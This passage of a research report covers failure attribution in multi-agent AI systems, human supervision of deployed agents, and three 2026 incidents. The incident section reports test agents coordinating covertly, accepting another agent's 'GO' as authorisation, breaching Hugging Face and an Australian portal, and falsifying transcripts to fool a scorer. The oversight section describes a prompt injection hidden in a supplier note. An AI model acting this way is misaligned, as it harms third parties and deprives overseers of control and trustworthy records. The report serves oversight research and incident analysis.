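Attribution under TraceElephant's rule thus depends on the agents' assigned duties as well as on cause. TraceElephant's formal definition does not mention duties and calls failure inevitable only when every feasible continuation fails. Under that definition, a wrong date might not make failure inevitable even if the only remaining check is by a verifier assigned to check spelling, because the verifier might happen to notice the date. Annotators therefore need to know each agent's job to decide which chances of recovery count, which is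 another reason to keep the agents' instructions with the trace.

The two definitions are useful for different purposes. The company may want to stop the research agent from inventing dates and also find out why the verifier approved one. If the verifier had no access to sources, blaming it would conflict with Porter and colleagues' principle that a duty should be achievable. The company would then have to look at whoever designed the verifier's role. Neither definition determines who is legally liable.

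Researchers sometimes define the decisive step differently from the benchmark they test on. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes it as the point where failure becomes unrecoverable, but tests its method on Who&When, which defines it as the earliest step whose correction would make the task succeed. A method could correctly identify the step under its own definition and still be scored as wrong.

### When experts disagree about the label

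Who&When's annotators were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels. Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 of its runs and considered the label uncertain in 14. Nine of those 14 contained several separate attempts, each with its own possible mistake. In five, the agents coordinated badly. For example, an orchestrator told a browsing agent to click a button that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

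Uncertain labels can make a method look worse than it is. GPT-5's step accuracy was 53 per cent on the 15 runs with clear labels, but 7 per cent on the 14 runs with uncertain labels.

MP-Bench, a benchmark by In and colleagues, accepts several answers to the question of which step caused a failure. Three experts independently marked every step they considered a cause of failure in 289 runs, without having to reach a consensus. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2 per cent were marked by all three, and 56.1 per cent were marked by just one.

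MP-Bench ranks the steps by the share of experts who marked them, then compares this ranking with a model's. The score adds up

g_r / log₂(r + 1)

over the model's list, where g_r is the share of experts who marked the step in position r. Dividing by the total for the best possible order gives a score between 0 and 1. Suppose all three experts mark the research agent's invented date and one also marks the verifier's approval. A model that lists the two steps in the opposite order still scores about 0.80.

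On the first five steps of each list, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.80 for short runs and 0.58 for long ones, while random rankings scored 0.42 and 0.24. In and colleagues conclude that models had seemed poor at attribution mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. Their results partly support this, but ranking scores are not directly comparable with step accuracy, which is a stricter measure. Some of the steps that only one expert marked may also have been marked by mistake. An investigator would still find a ranked list of possible steps more useful than one confident answer that is often wrong.

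### Larger data sets with planted errors

Causing failures deliberately also avoids disputed labels. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, according to *ReCast* (2026). Its creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept those that then failed, so they know which change caused the failure. Only 1,750 of the runs involve several agents and use text alone. *CoEvo-RSI* leaves out the single-agent runs because existing methods already solve nearly all of them.

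Planted errors also provide enough examples to train specialised models. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, trained a model that links each step to the agent that took it and to the surrounding steps. On TracerTraj, an automatically labelled data set, it identified the right agent in 81.0 per cent of runs and the right step in 63.3 per cent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given only a prompt, reached 54.3 and 32.7 per cent.

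These results may not carry over to failures that arise naturally. A planted error may stand out more than one an agent makes by itself, and a trained model may learn to recognise how the errors were planted. Natural failures can also have several contributing causes, as Ma and colleagues found.

### From failed tasks to broken rules

All these data sets consist of runs that failed at their task. The courier run would not qualify because, although the team broke a rule along the way, it wrote the complaint and sent it to the right firm.

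The definition of a decisive error could be adapted by replacing task failure with a policy violation. Let V(τ) be 1 if run τ breaks the policy and 0 otherwise. The responsible step would then be the earliest mistake whose correction changes V from 1 to 0. But a run in which the agents do nothing also has V = 0, so a test would have to require that the corrected run still completes its task.

It would also need a clear idea of what counts as a mistake. The data agent could have returned only order numbers, but no rule required this. If returning more was not a mistake, the earliest mistake may be the orchestrator's decision to include the table or its failure to pass on the approval condition. Paduraru and colleagues' trace contracts identify the earliest mistake by the first broken condition, but this works only if the company has already written the relevant condition.

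The closest existing data set is TrajErrBench, which *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) introduced in August. It contains 486 failed runs with human labels, 400 of them from τ²-Bench's customer-service tasks. Three people labelled each run, and at least two agreed in 98.2 per cent of the τ²-Bench cases. But each τ²-Bench run has only one service agent, so these runs cannot show how well a method traces a violation through a handoff. They can also fail without breaking the policy.

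## What is documented about deployed agents and their human supervision

Researchers set up most of the systems in the experiments above and could log whatever they needed. Outsiders know much less about the agents that companies sell and use every day. Developers publish little about how people can supervise their products. Usage data from one large developer shows that users approve almost every action they are asked about, and in experiments, reviewers let many bad actions through.

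### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 widely used agent products. Twelve are chat applications with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. Five operate a browser, phone or computer, and 13 are platforms on which businesses build their own agents, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio. To qualify, a product had to make at least three tool calls on its own, be able to change things outside the conversation and handle general-purpose tasks. The product or its developer also had to be prominent, for example through a company valuation of at least $1 billion.

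Each entry has 45 fields on subjects such as approval requirements, monitoring and safety tests. Seven of the researchers filled them in from public documentation, websites, demonstrations and papers, and another researcher checked each entry. The entries cover information up to 31 December 2025. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23 per cent replied, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The 2025 edition was still current on the AI Agent Index website in June 2026, and the researchers continue to accept corrections.

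### Five levels of autonomy

The Index describes a product's autonomy by the user's remaining role, using a five-level scale that Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed in 2025. The table applies the scale to the courier letter.

| Level | User's role | How the letter goes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The account manager directs each step and makes the decisions |
| 2 | Collaborator | The manager and the agent plan and write the letter together |
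| 3 | Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks for the manager's preferences, such as how firm to be |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does everything but asks for permission to send |
| 5 | Observer | The agent sends the letter while the manager watches |

Chat products mostly operate at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. On business platforms, a person designs the agent at level 1 or 2, but the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, starting by itself when an email arrives or a database changes. A single product can also cover several levels. ChatGPT Agent, for example, operates at levels 2 to 4, so a user may not realise that a request will lead to actions on a website as well as an answer.

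These levels describe how a product is meant to work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if a person approves everything as a formality, the agent's real autonomy is higher than its stated level, and therefore treats the quality of approvals as something an organisation has to test.

### What developers publish about oversight

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact, which makes 240 entries for the 30 products. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them. The share of missing entries was 66 per cent for business platforms, 60 per cent for browser agents and 44 per cent for chat products. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight fields. Other parts of the Index bear more directly on supervision:

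- **Traces:** ten products show detailed traces of the agent's actions along with its reasoning, and six show summarised reasoning without detailed records of tool calls.
- **Monitoring:** twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only tell users when they have reached a usage limit.
- **Approval:** three command-line tools ask before sensitive operations such as editing files, while four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as payments.
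- **Stopping:** twenty document a way to pause or stop the agent. Four that act autonomously do not: Alibaba's Mobile-Agent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n.
- **Communication with other agents:** six support the A2A protocol, all of them business platforms.

On some business platforms, customers can only stop all their agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A company might hesitate to do either when only one agent is behaving oddly. A trace shown on the user's screen may not be a durable record.

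Outsiders can find it hard to tell that an agent is involved. For 21 products, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the product tells users or third parties by default that they are dealing with AI. ChatGPT Agent was the only product that cryptographically signed its requests to websites, which lets a website verify where a request came from.

### Control split between suppliers

Several parties can shape one agent. In HubSpot Breeze, OpenAI supplies the models, and HubSpot selects among them automatically. HubSpot also provides the software that runs the agent and the templates for its instructions. The customer fills in the templates and decides what starts the agent, which tools it may use and whether its actions need approval. Approval is on by default, but an agent that starts automatically can work in the background without approval, which puts it at level 5.

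If a Breeze agent overwrote hundreds of customer records after someone imported a faulty list, the cause could be the model, HubSpot's template or the customer's choice of trigger. An investigator might need information from the model's developer, HubSpot and the customer. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use of its platform, and its customers have no way to inspect how the model works. Staufer and colleagues conclude that no single organisation bears clear responsibility in such arrangements.

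Divided control also makes safety tests harder to interpret. OpenAI's tests of a model do not cover the tools, triggers and permissions that a HubSpot customer later adds. HubSpot had an outside company test Breeze's security, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results. HubSpot limits the possible damage by keeping Breeze's actions mostly within the customer's own databases and tools.

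With ChatGPT Agent, by contrast, OpenAI controls both the model and the software around it and can see how people use the product. Even OpenAI has limited control over the outside tools and websites the agent uses.

### Limits of the public record

An empty field in the Index means that Staufer and colleagues found no public information about a feature, which the product may still have. HubSpot, for example, may have a stop control that its public documentation doesn't describe. They also did not test the products, so a documented stop button may not work in the middle of a task.

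The Index leaves out companies' internal systems, agents for a single field such as law, and frameworks for developers such as LangGraph. It therefore excludes many multi-agent systems that organisations build for themselves. Its sources are in English and Mandarin, so it may understate what developers document in other languages.

Some entries are already out of date. At the end of 2025, Claude Code by default asked users to confirm sensitive operations. In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default on most of its subscription plans, partly because of how users had responded to the confirmation requests.

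### How people supervise Claude Code

Claude Code is mainly a coding agent, but it can run almost any command on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the periods between the agent starting work and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

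Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction. An interruption does not always mean the user caught a mistake. In 32 per cent of cases the user was adding technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

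The same study looked at nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in 73 per cent of the calls, and 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67 per cent) than in the simplest ones (87 per cent). Claude classified the calls and sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when they had none, so Anthropic treats the figures for involvement as upper bounds. Anthropic also could not link the calls into complete runs.

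Claude Code users rarely refuse permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93 per cent, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97 per cent. However, users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks.

Many users also turn off permission requests, wholly or in part. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission checks. About 43 per cent of active command-line users have a rule that approves every command for a program such as Python, which in practice lets the agent run almost any code. OpenAI found that a "sizable minority" of the internal users of its coding agent had the same kind of rule.

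A careful reviewer would approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were harmless, so a 97 per cent approval rate does not by itself prove that reviewers are careless. Finding out whether they pay attention requires showing them actions they ought to refuse.

### Do reviewers catch bad actions?

Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous permission requests, using 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which it would never run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those shown after 50 or more requests.

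The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, although they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic was also arguing for its own feature. Willison (2026), an independent developer, comments on the study in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He agrees that constant requests do not lead to safe behaviour, but he notes that the automated reviewer still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

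People did considerably better in an independently funded experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these overreaching actions. When a model approved some actions and passed the rest to the participant, the figure was 53.9 per cent.

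A third group set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40 per cent of the unwanted actions, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what the assistant proposed. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. The rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to about 11 per person, but after counting the time spent writing the rules, the time saved was too small to distinguish from chance.

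The unwanted actions in Yan's study were not all harmful. When every action required approval, 88 per cent of participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and 21 per cent let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some participants may have welcomed the extra help. They also read plain descriptions of 18 actions, many of them questionable, whereas Anthropic's testers had to notice one dangerous command among many routine ones.

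### How information changes the decision

A reviewer who pays full attention may still lack the facts needed to refuse. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file has an ordinary name, but, as in the courier example, the request does not show where the data came from.

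Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions:

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
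| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

With more information, reviewers made fewer bad approvals, but they took more than twice as long per decision and refused slightly more legitimate actions. The benefit of reorganising the log is less certain. The adjusted difference between the last two rows was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Violations that depended on several earlier steps are the most like failures in a multi-agent system, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 of these with each display.

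A clearer display can also give reviewers too much confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In one study, participants supervised three tasks at once, which is closer to supervising a team of agents than most such experiments are. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at one task, calculating a family's savings from annual aquarium passes, ended with a wrong answer. In another task, the agent logged that it had added three items to a shopping basket, and the participant believed the log although the basket contained only two.

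Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, the effect on accuracy remains uncertain.

### The case against approving everything

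Critics of step-by-step approval argue that it becomes a formality as requests increase. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that users have to supervise the agent while pursuing their own goals, and identifies badly designed interfaces and cognitive biases as further obstacles. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, time pressure and fatigue affected how closely people watched their agents.

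Reports of actual mishaps are consistent with this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command without explaining its effect on the files. Some reports had both problems.

If attention is limited, asking about fewer actions could be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes this argument with a model of a reviewer who tires, not with a study of people. Anthropic's figures allow a rough calculation. Let s be the share of dangerous actions that a filter passes to a reviewer, and r the share of those that the reviewer refuses. The reviewer then stops

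s × r

of all dangerous actions. If every action goes to the reviewer, s = 1, but r might fall to 5 per cent. A filter that passed on only half of the dangerous actions, but kept requests rare enough for r to stay at 17 per cent, would lead the reviewer to stop 8.5 per cent. The filter would come out ahead as long as it passed on more than about 29 per cent of the dangerous actions. Both results are still very poor, so asking less often is not enough by itself.

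Human approval appears to work better under some conditions. Reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' study refused about three-quarters of forbidden actions when they could see the evidence, and Claude Code users often reject whole plans. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants were less likely to fall for manipulative website designs in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent, although they paid less attention to the rest of the page. Approval seems most useful when requests are few, the consequences are visible and the reviewer has enough time.

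Software can handle the clearer cases. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where data came from, much as FORGE does, and blocks an action if it finds a violation or lacks the evidence to decide. In simulated attacks on two small models, it reduced forbidden actions from 52 to 6 out of 120 runs for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. However, each model completed four fewer of the 120 legitimate tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the undecided cases to a person, with an explanation of what evidence is missing.

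*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly describes growing support for matching the type of oversight to a task's length and stakes. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It also opposes laws that would require approval of every action, arguing that what matters is whether a person can intervene effectively. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that position, but its experiment and Hossain and colleagues' results both suggest that legally requiring approval would not by itself guarantee much protection.

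Under selective approval, reviewers may stop looking for bad requests if they rarely see one. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were malicious, but a reviewer in a well-run company might go months without seeing a bad one. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. It also recommends occasionally showing them a seriously wrong proposal that the software will block even if they approve it. The courier company could run such a test by sending the account manager a letter to review with a table of invented customers attached.

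### What organisations say about their agents

Surveys suggest that many organisations cannot closely supervise their agents because they lack a complete list of them. The surveys below all come from, or have links to, companies that sell security products or consulting, and they record what respondents believe about their own organisations. They are more useful for comparing answers to different questions than for estimating figures for all companies.

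Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that 47 per cent of the 202 technology and security leaders whom Enterprise Management Associates surveyed for Cequence Security lacked a reliable list of their agents. In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in a study commissioned by Token Security. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* reports that 68 per cent were confident they could monitor their agents, yet 82 per cent had discovered agents they did not know about. Only 21 per cent had a formal process for retiring agents, so old ones may keep their passwords and permissions.

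None of these surveys gives the share of organisations that have a named owner for each agent. The closest figure is in Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026), which reports on a survey of 3,600 managers about AI in general, by Vanson Bourne with the consultancy Avanade. In that survey, 37 per cent say that AI has confused who owns a decision. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio argues that the business leader who approved an agent's use should own the outcome, while the head of security should be responsible for the agent's access limits and how quickly someone can stop it. Otherwise, he says, the security team becomes the owner by default.

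Survey answers about logging depend heavily on the question. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, with comment from Illumio. In that survey, 84 per cent said they could see how AI accesses their data and systems, but only 49 per cent could see and audit every action an agent takes. In the Cequence survey, just over 46 per cent could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's activity over the previous 30 days.

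Work is even harder to trace when it passes through several agents. The security company Salt Labs surveyed more than 380 professionals, and 77 per cent said their agents chain actions across other agents, tools and software interfaces. Only 12.5 per cent could consistently trace the whole path from the original instruction to the outcome, according to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*. This figure is the most directly relevant to multi-agent systems, but Salt sells products that address the problem.

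The consultancy EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), published on 3 December, reports the largest and newest survey specifically about agents. EY and Oxford Economics questioned 1,754 business and government leaders. Fifty-two per cent said their organisations monitor most or all of their agents live, and 65 per cent said they can immediately stop an agent or remove its access. Only 6 per cent can monitor, detect errors and recover from them across most or all of their agents. Among organisations whose agents had attempted incorrect actions, 77 per cent of those in this 6 per cent stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62 per cent of the others. EY notes that this is a correlation, and organisations with better controls may also have more experienced staff or give their agents easier work.

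## How three incidents of 2026 were detected, traced and reported

Three incidents from mid-2026 left unusually detailed public records of who noticed an agent's misconduct and whom they told. In the largest, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. In another, agents being tested at a UK government institute targeted outside people and organisations. In the third, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal without permission. All three happened while organisations were training or testing models, rather than in ordinary business use.

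### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. Two members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research later investigated. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), states that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

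About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without its usual safeguards. The agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied private data and code.

The timeline below combines that investigation with the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

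| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | After a security alert, responders find that agents in a test are using a message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal server, and OpenAI starts rebuilding it |
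| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which eventually shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert reaches OpenAI; about five and a half hours later, responders begin stopping the tests |
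| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face could see what the attacker had done but did not know who had launched the attack, while OpenAI had the agents' records but did not know about the victim. OpenAI's responders made the connection when they found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account during its own investigation.

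### Warnings that did not reach the right people

OpenAI staff had seen the agents' message board twice before the attack, but the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know how significant it was. They treated the problem as a security fault, fixed the known weakness and let testing resume.

OpenAI's two reports differ slightly on how serious this failure was. The technical report says early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should have". Neither report names a person responsible for acting on the signals, and OpenAI was still reviewing its response process in late August.

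### Separate runs that were not separate

The agents delegated work to one another on the board, although they were not formally a multi-agent system. Each agent had its own task, sandbox and transcript, so OpenAI had no orchestrator to inspect and no rules about which agent could give work to another. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to that agent.

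Agents also accepted approvals from one another. In one example from OpenAI, an agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. A reviewer with only the first agent's transcript would see the approval, but would need to know who sent it to recognise that it was invalid.

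Faulty test tasks gave many agents the same reason to cooperate. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these 198 may be impossible. They made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Reviewed separately, each run would have looked like an ordinary failure. Comparing the runs would have shown many stuck agents turning to the same server.

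Some agents refused to take part in the attack, but none is known to have reported it. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for attempts to warn a human and found none, though between three and six agents briefly considered it.

OpenAI already had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run on these tests. It might have helped even if it had checked each run separately, because many agents wrote openly about the board. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The estimate is weak evidence of how well they would handle a different incident, because OpenAI improved them using what it learned from this one.

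### Reconstructing the attack from outside and inside

Hugging Face first noticed the attack through software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company then had to analyze about 17,600 actions, most of which had failed. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as calling manual reconstruction impractical. The company used AI agents instead and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

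The first models Hugging Face tried refused much of this work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers. Running the model there also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

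Hugging Face, as an outsider, could see only part of what happened. Its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), refers to "the agent" in the singular and interprets the intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test. Wijk and colleagues had the agents' reasoning and messages, so they could identify hundreds of participants. They also found that the agents were trying more to learn how the test was scored than to steal answers.

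The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The original plan was for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data.

| Visit | Records available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 280 transcripts selected by OpenAI, and 1.2 million message-board entries that arrived late on the last day | Too much uncertainty for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same records, with more time to analyse them | The transcripts appeared to contain only a minority of the relevant activity; OpenAI later estimated 30 per cent |
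| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them from a simple search for agents that had used the board | The investigators could follow projects across agents, and discovered that agents had falsified some records |

The board has far more entries (1.2 million) than messages because agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries. If the investigation had ended after the first visit, its report would have missed the falsified records.

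The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could request data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the research model behind most of the attack. Wijk and colleagues took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also disclose that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

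Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour but excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident. The account of why staff did not act on the warnings in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

### How reliable were the records?

To check whether the transcripts were complete, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and searched for the agents that had written them. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. They estimate that the transcripts contain slightly over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. Some parts were missing because an agent's sandbox had restarted or its transcript had ended early. The transcripts also did not record when each action happened, so the investigators had to estimate the times.

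More seriously, agents had altered some of the records. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, the recorded tool calls or results did not match what had happened. The agents were trying to deceive the test's automatic scorer, and there is little sign that they were trying to mislead human investigators. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious trials, but could not rule out subtler ones.

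OpenAI's technical report states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both findings can be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators received.

A tamper-evident log would not have solved this problem, because these entries were false when they were written. The transcripts did show the agents' preparations, so an investigator could tell when a record became doubtful. Fuller traces led to better answers in the experiments on failure attribution, but those experiments did not test traces that an agent had falsified.

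The investigation had another weakness. There was so much material that Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These AI assistants produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators found no case of deliberate deception by the assistants, but were not confident they would have noticed it. Hugging Face avoided this conflict of interest by using a model from another developer.

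### The UK test and the Australian portal

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident in the same month. AISI gave agents a security challenge 122 times, with internet access and some safeguards turned off, according to its *Incident Report*. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to push for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code.

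The activity began on 25 July, but AISI's security monitoring did not raise an alert until 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within about an hour. The alert came from general monitoring of network traffic, since AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran. AISI later notified GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to inform the users the agent had contacted.

Most of this activity came from a single agent. However, one agent also left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. As at OpenAI, runs meant to be separate influenced one another.

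Notification took much longer in the Australian case. On 18 June an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal run by the government agency Services Australia. Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files* reports that government systems did not detect the access. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

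Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post based on press reports and OpenAI's account, gives the later dates. OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. It told Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the access. It sent the notice by email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Services Australia read the email on 11 September, informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

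OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In the Hugging Face case, it told the victim on the day it made the connection. OpenAI's explanation does not settle whether the law required earlier notice in Australia.

Press reports attribute the Australian access to a single agent, and none describes agents working together. OpenAI's statement refers to "models", but it also covers activity on several other government websites. The case is therefore more relevant to detection and notification than to the supervision of a team of agents.

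| | Hugging Face | UK test | Australian portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful activity | 11–13 July | 25–28 July | 18 June |
| When the agents' operator noticed | 19 July, after earlier warnings about the same test | 28 July | Mid-August |
| How it noticed | Security alert | Security alert | Review of old runs |
| When it told the affected organisation | 20 July | Before publishing its report | 10 September |

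### What the cases say about frequency

These incidents show that such failures can happen, but not how often they occur. In the UK test, nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 included unauthorised actions. This 21 per cent rate cannot be applied to other uses of the model, because all the runs involved one unusual challenge and some agents reused what an earlier agent had left behind.

The number of known incidents also depends on who looks for them. OpenAI might not have found the Australian case without the review that followed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic searched past transcripts for signs of internet access. A filter first flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity. This is some evidence that severe cases are rare in those records, though the result depends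 on how well the filter and Claude recognised them.

The three cases cannot establish how often ordinary business systems break their rules, because those systems run under different conditions. They usually have more safeguards than these tests did, and their tasks do not ask agents to attack software. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise test infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. But a business may deliberately let its agents communicate and give them access to real email and customer records.

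### What the organisations changed

Hugging Face improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It advises other companies to choose and test a model for investigations before they need one. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and it is adding live monitoring that can block actions outside a test's scope. It is also checking that tasks have a legitimate solution and auditing past tests for similar behaviour. The Australian government set up a task force and began a forensic investigation, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*.

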